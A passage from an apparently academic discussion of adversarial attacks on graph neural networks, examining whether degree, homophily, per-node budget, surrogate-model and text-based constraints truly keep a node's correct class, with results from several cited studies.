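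The paper is less consistent about RUNG, another defence that gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes. In the evasion tests, RUNG's misclassification rate fell from 18.6% on the citation networks to 1.5% on the Wikipedia networks. The main text calls RUNG the best defence on the Wikipedia networks, while an appendix cites the same drop as a sign that it becomes unstable there. Either could be true, and deleting all the edges and counting how many predictions change would help to decide between them.

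GNNGuard may also be over-robust on graphs where it works as intended. In the synthetic model, links to dissimilar nodes of the other class are as informative about a node's class as any other links, but GNNGuard discards them. The similar-looking neighbours it keeps barely change a GNN's average. GNNGuard should therefore have a high over-robust share under both $\ell_2$-strong and $\ell_2$-weak. Running it on the 2023 graphs would test this.

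## Restricting attacks to changes that keep a node's class

If attackers could make only changes that leave a node's correct class the same, over-robustness could not distort a robustness test. Researchers have proposed several restrictions meant to achieve this, or at least to keep an attack inconspicuous. On the synthetic graphs, the log-odds formula, in which each link counts for about 1.44, shows whether a restriction works.

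### Preserving degrees

Gosch and colleagues show that an attacker can satisfy a much stricter version of the 2018 degree-distribution test and still change nodes' classes. Suppose nodes $i$ and $j$, both of one class, are linked, and so are $u$ and $v$, both of the other class. The attacker replaces these two links with links from $i$ to $v$ and from $u$ to $j$. All four nodes keep their exact degree, but each has lost a neighbour of its own class and gained one of the other class.

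This swap lowers the log-odds of a node's class by 2.88. The node at its class centre with $K = 1.5$ and one same-class neighbour starts at 2.565, so a single swap takes it to −0.315 and changes its correct class. An attacker who repeats the swap across the graph turns a network where most links join nodes of the same class into one where most links join nodes of different classes, without changing any node's degree.

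The test can also reject harmless changes. A new link between two nodes of the same class strengthens the evidence for each node's class, but it also changes both nodes' degrees. This helps explain why the test had almost no effect on over-robustness under Nettack on the synthetic power-law graphs.

Degree assortativity, the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of a link, does no better. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, which introduced the SGA attack, proposed measuring how noticeable an attack is by the change in this correlation. An attacker can keep the correlation constant by swapping only links whose ends have matching degrees, such as two links that each join a node of degree 1 to a node of degree 2. Such pairs are easy to find in networks where most nodes have few neighbours.

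Swapping ends between two links within the same class leaves every node with the same number of same-class neighbours, but it can change the assortativity if the degrees differ. According to Gosch and colleagues, the attacks examined in the SGA paper changed assortativity by a few per cent at most, and by less than 1% on Cora and Pubmed, but were still very effective. A limit on assortativity changes that allowed ordinary variation would hardly have constrained them.

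### Keeping neighbours similar

Node-centric homophily comes from *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022). It measures how closely a node's features resemble those of its neighbours:

$$h_u = \cos\Big(X_u,\; \sum_{j} \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\Big)$$

$X_u$ is the feature list of node $u$, the sum runs over its neighbours, and $d$ is a node's degree. The cosine is 1 if $X_u$ and the weighted sum have the same proportions. For a paper, this means the weighted sum of its neighbours' words has the same mix of words as the paper.

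The homophily measure applies to single nodes, which improves on the degree tests, but it doesn't use class labels. The $\ell_2$-weak attack links the target to nodes of the other class that have similar features. If a new neighbour's features match the target's exactly, homophily cannot fall, but the log-odds of the old class still fall by 1.44. Gosch and colleagues argue informally that, in a large enough graph, the attacker will nearly always find enough such nodes to change the class of a low-degree node before its homophily changes much. Conversely, a link to an unusual paper on the same subject lowers homophily but supports the correct class.

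The 2022 paper introduced the measure for attacks that inject fake nodes. It is useful there because injected nodes with invented features produced homophily values that did not occur in the original graph, and a threshold can exclude those values. Changing edges between existing nodes shifted the distribution of homophily values only slightly.

A later experiment found the same when the injected nodes were real users. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) attacked fake-news detectors by adding users from other news stories to a story's network of retweets. Graph transformers are models in which a node can draw on information from every other node, not just its neighbours. Even when the attacker could change 25% of the edges, homophily did not fall noticeably. On one of the two datasets, it mostly rose as the attacker was allowed to change more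 edges. Foth and colleagues conclude that homophily probably doesn't capture the feature differences that the models use for their predictions.

### A budget for every node

Limiting the number of changes at each node addresses the problem more directly, because a node's correct class depends on its own edges. In their work on adversarial training, Gosch and colleagues calculate that a global budget of 5% of the edges in Cora-ML allows 798 changes, while a paper in that dataset has 5.68 neighbours on average and most have fewer than three. The 798 seems to count each edge twice, since Yuan and colleagues list 8,158 links for Cora-ML, and 5% of that is 408. But even 408 changes are about 70 times the average number of neighbours. When Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with global budgets of 10% and 25%, most of the successfully attacked nodes had received more changes than they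 had neighbours.

LR-BCD extends the PR-BCD attack by limiting the edge changes at each node. It sorts the possible changes by their scores from PR-BCD's gradient steps and goes down the list, accepting a change only if the global budget and the budgets of both of the edge's nodes have room left. This greedy selection avoids the much harder calculation of finding the closest set of scores that satisfies all the limits at once, so the attack scales as well as PR-BCD.

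In most experiments, each node's limit was half its degree, rounded down. On Cora-ML with a global budget of 25%, an ordinary GCN had 48.5% accuracy under LR-BCD and 38.0% under PR-BCD, while an adversarially trained GPRGNN had 74.4% and 69.0%. The two GPRGNN figures come from different models, each trained against the attack used to test it, so the 5.4-point gap reflects differences in both attack and training.

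Results on Citeseer separate the two effects. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a global budget of 25% for both attacks.

| Model | Trained against | No attack | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | – | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
| GPRGNN | PR-BCD | 72.6 | 68.5 | 64.3 |

Each GPRGNN did best against the attack it had trained on, although the differences between the two are within the margin of error. Some of the last model's extra 3.4 points under PR-BCD, which would conventionally count as robustness, may come from predictions that should have changed, because training without a per-node limit can teach a model to ignore the graph.

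Half the degree is still a rough substitute for the semantic boundary. A node with one neighbour gets a budget of zero, so LR-BCD can neither remove its link nor add another, and can affect its prediction only by changing edges elsewhere in the graph. In the synthetic model, those edges don't affect the node's right class, so if the attack changes a correct prediction, the new prediction is wrong. But the test omits the direct attacks to which these nodes are most exposed. Most of those would have been valid tests, since at $K = 1.5$ one hostile link changes the right class of only about 19% of nodes with a single same-class neighbour. On ogbn-arxiv, where the limit was a quarter of the degree, papers with up to three neighbours could not be attacked directly.

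For nodes with more neighbours, the budget can be too large. Even one edge changes the right class of about 7% of nodes at $K = 1.5$, and how much a node can withstand depends on its neighbours' classes. A node with four neighbours gets a budget of two. If all four share its class, it still has a surplus of two same-class links after the worst attack. If one of the four belongs to the other class, the surplus falls from two to zero. The class then depends on the features alone, which favour the wrong class for about 23% of nodes. A tester who knows the neighbours' classes could set the budget by this surplus instead of the degree. On a real network, the tester would still have to guess how strongly a link indicates the class compared with the features.

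### Using a trained model as the reference

AHSG, which Yuan and colleagues first published in December 2024, is designed to preserve a node's class without counting its edges. It trains a two-layer GCN as a surrogate and treats the first layer's output as the meaning of each node. Yuan and colleagues assume that this output has one part shared by all nodes of a class and another that varies from node to node. A weighted mix of outputs from the same class should then keep the shared part.

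The attack chooses the weights so that the second layer misclassifies the mix, with a penalty for moving too far from the original output. It then searches for edge changes within the budget that make the first layer produce an output close to this mix.

The reference here is a model's hidden layer, which may be insensitive to the same changes as the model itself. If the layer averages features, its output barely changes when an attacker adds neighbours from the other class with similar features. A rule that accepted every graph with a similar hidden-layer output would therefore accept many over-robust examples.

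Yuan and colleagues did, however, include AHSG in their check with the Bayes classifier at $K = 0.5$. The Bayes classifier's accuracy was 92.4% on the clean graph, 90.3% under AHSG and 78.3% under GraD, the strongest of the competing attacks. The two attacks did similar damage to the GCN, whose accuracy fell from 72.4% to 58.6% under AHSG and to 59.3% under GraD. Most of AHSG's damage therefore probably consists of genuine adversarial examples, but these results don't support the same conclusion for GraD.

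Replacing one same-class neighbour with another can deceive a model. In the one-feature example with $K = 1.5$, suppose an attacker replaces the target's only neighbour, at 0.75, with another node of the same class at −1. About 4% of the class lies at −1 or lower. The average over the target and its neighbour falls from 0.75 to −0.125, so the simple classifier changes its prediction, but the log-odds stay at 2.565 because the neighbour's class is the same. AHSG may be finding such changes, since it mixes outputs within one class.

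The check covers a single value of $K$, and Yuan and colleagues don't state how many edges the attacks changed there. On Cora, AHSG reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.3% to 64.6% by changing 10% of the edges, compared with 67.3% for GraD. It is unknown whether the papers in Cora kept their correct classes after these changes, and AHSG sets no limit on edge changes per node.

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, measure the disturbance that each added link causes. Their "noise" for a link between target $u$ and node $v$ is

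$$\frac{-\sum_i h_{u,i}\,\ln h_{v,i}}{\sqrt{(n_u+1)(n_v+1)}}$$

where $h_{u,i}$ is the probability that a surrogate GCN gives class $i$ at node $u$, and $n_u$ is the number of $u$'s neighbours plus one. The noise is high if the model considers the two nodes very different and if $v$ has few links.

This number measures how a new link affects a GCN, not how it affects the node's correct class. Suppose the GCN gives the target probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes. A new neighbour with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 makes the numerator 2.08, while one with 0.9 and 0.1 makes it 0.33. If both neighbours belong to the second class, they are equally strong evidence under the synthetic model. A limit on noise would block the first link and allow the second, the kind that reveals over-robustness.

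Fang and colleagues use the noise to find strong attacks, not to restrict them. Their best method misled a GCN on 96.8% of the targets on Cora, against 90.4% for Nettack. To restrict attacks, they use a budget equal to the target's degree, which they describe as the usual way to keep an attack unnoticeable. On Cora, every link this method added went to a paper of a different class, so at least half of each target's neighbours were then from other classes.

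Whether the added links change the target's correct class depends partly on how they are spread among the other classes. On Cora, only 31% went to the class that the model considered second most likely for the target, and the rest were divided among the remaining classes. On Pubmed, which has three classes, 89% went to the second most likely class. That class therefore gained much more support than on Cora, which makes a change in the correct class more plausible.

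### Readable text

In a text-attributed graph, each node has readable text instead of just a list of numbers. This removes one of the obstacles that Zügner and colleagues described, since a person can read a paper's title and judge whether the paper still belongs to its subject.

An attacker can also change a node's text. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BadGraph, which uses a language model to attack both the links and the text. For each target paper, the language model removes the link to the most closely related neighbour and adds one to an unrelated paper. In one example, a paper on separating mixed signals loses its link to another paper on the same problem and gains one to "Type Inheritance in Strongly Typed Genetic Programming". In the text attack, the language model takes a keyword from the unrelated paper and rewrites the target's title to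 fit that paper's category while keeping some of the original words.

When the model under attack is itself a language model, rewriting the titles lowers accuracy much more than changing the links. On Cora, DeepSeek-V3 classified 71.9% of papers correctly before the attack, 67.0% when only the links had changed, 25.6% when only the titles had changed, and 17.0% after both changes. But the attacker had asked for titles that fit another category. If a new title does fit that category, a model that predicts it has classified the title correctly, and a model that keeps the old category may be over-robust.

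Chen and colleagues argue that the attack is stealthy because it barely changes homophily. On ogbn-arxiv, average homophily over edges fell only from 0.8184 to 0.8181, while DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 22.6%. But changing 0.26% of the edges can hardly move an average over the whole graph, whatever happens at the targets. Asking people to classify the original and rewritten titles, as Tramèr and colleagues did with digits, would be a much better test of whether the nodes kept their class.

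### Rules from the application

Knowledge of the application can also show which changes to forbid. Foth and colleagues used such a rule on CLUSTER, a dataset of synthetic graphs that each contain six groups of nodes. Only one node per group has a label, and the model has to assign all the others to the right group. An attacker who rewires a labelled node into another group removes the only evidence of the old group's label, so the correct labels for all the nodes in that group can change.

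With a budget of 1% of the edges, an attack reduced the accuracy of GRIT, a graph transformer, from 79.0% to 44.1%. When the attacker could not change the edges of labelled nodes, accuracy fell only to 65.3%, so more than half of the original drop depended on the edges of those few nodes. The remaining drop is better evidence of fragility. A budget of 1% is about 20 edges in these graphs, and nodes have more than 30 neighbours on average, so the attack probably changed the true class of few nodes.

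The fake-news experiments restrict the attacker to changes that could happen on a social network. Every added node must be a real user with unchanged features. The attacker must leave the news story and the original retweets as they are, and the result must still be a valid tree of retweets that starts from the story. Under these rules and a budget of 10%, the accuracy of Graphormer, another graph transformer, fell from 98% to 38% on stories about celebrities, measured on 50 test graphs. Random additions reduced it to about 62%.

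Here the class belongs to the whole graph instead of a single node, and it depends on whether the story is fake, which is a fact outside the graph. Changing who shares a story doesn't change whether it is true, so the original label stays correct. The rules give much less assurance that the evidence still supports that label. The detector uses the retweeting users as evidence, and adding enough users who usually share fake news could make "fake" the better guess, even though every account is real and every retweet is possible.
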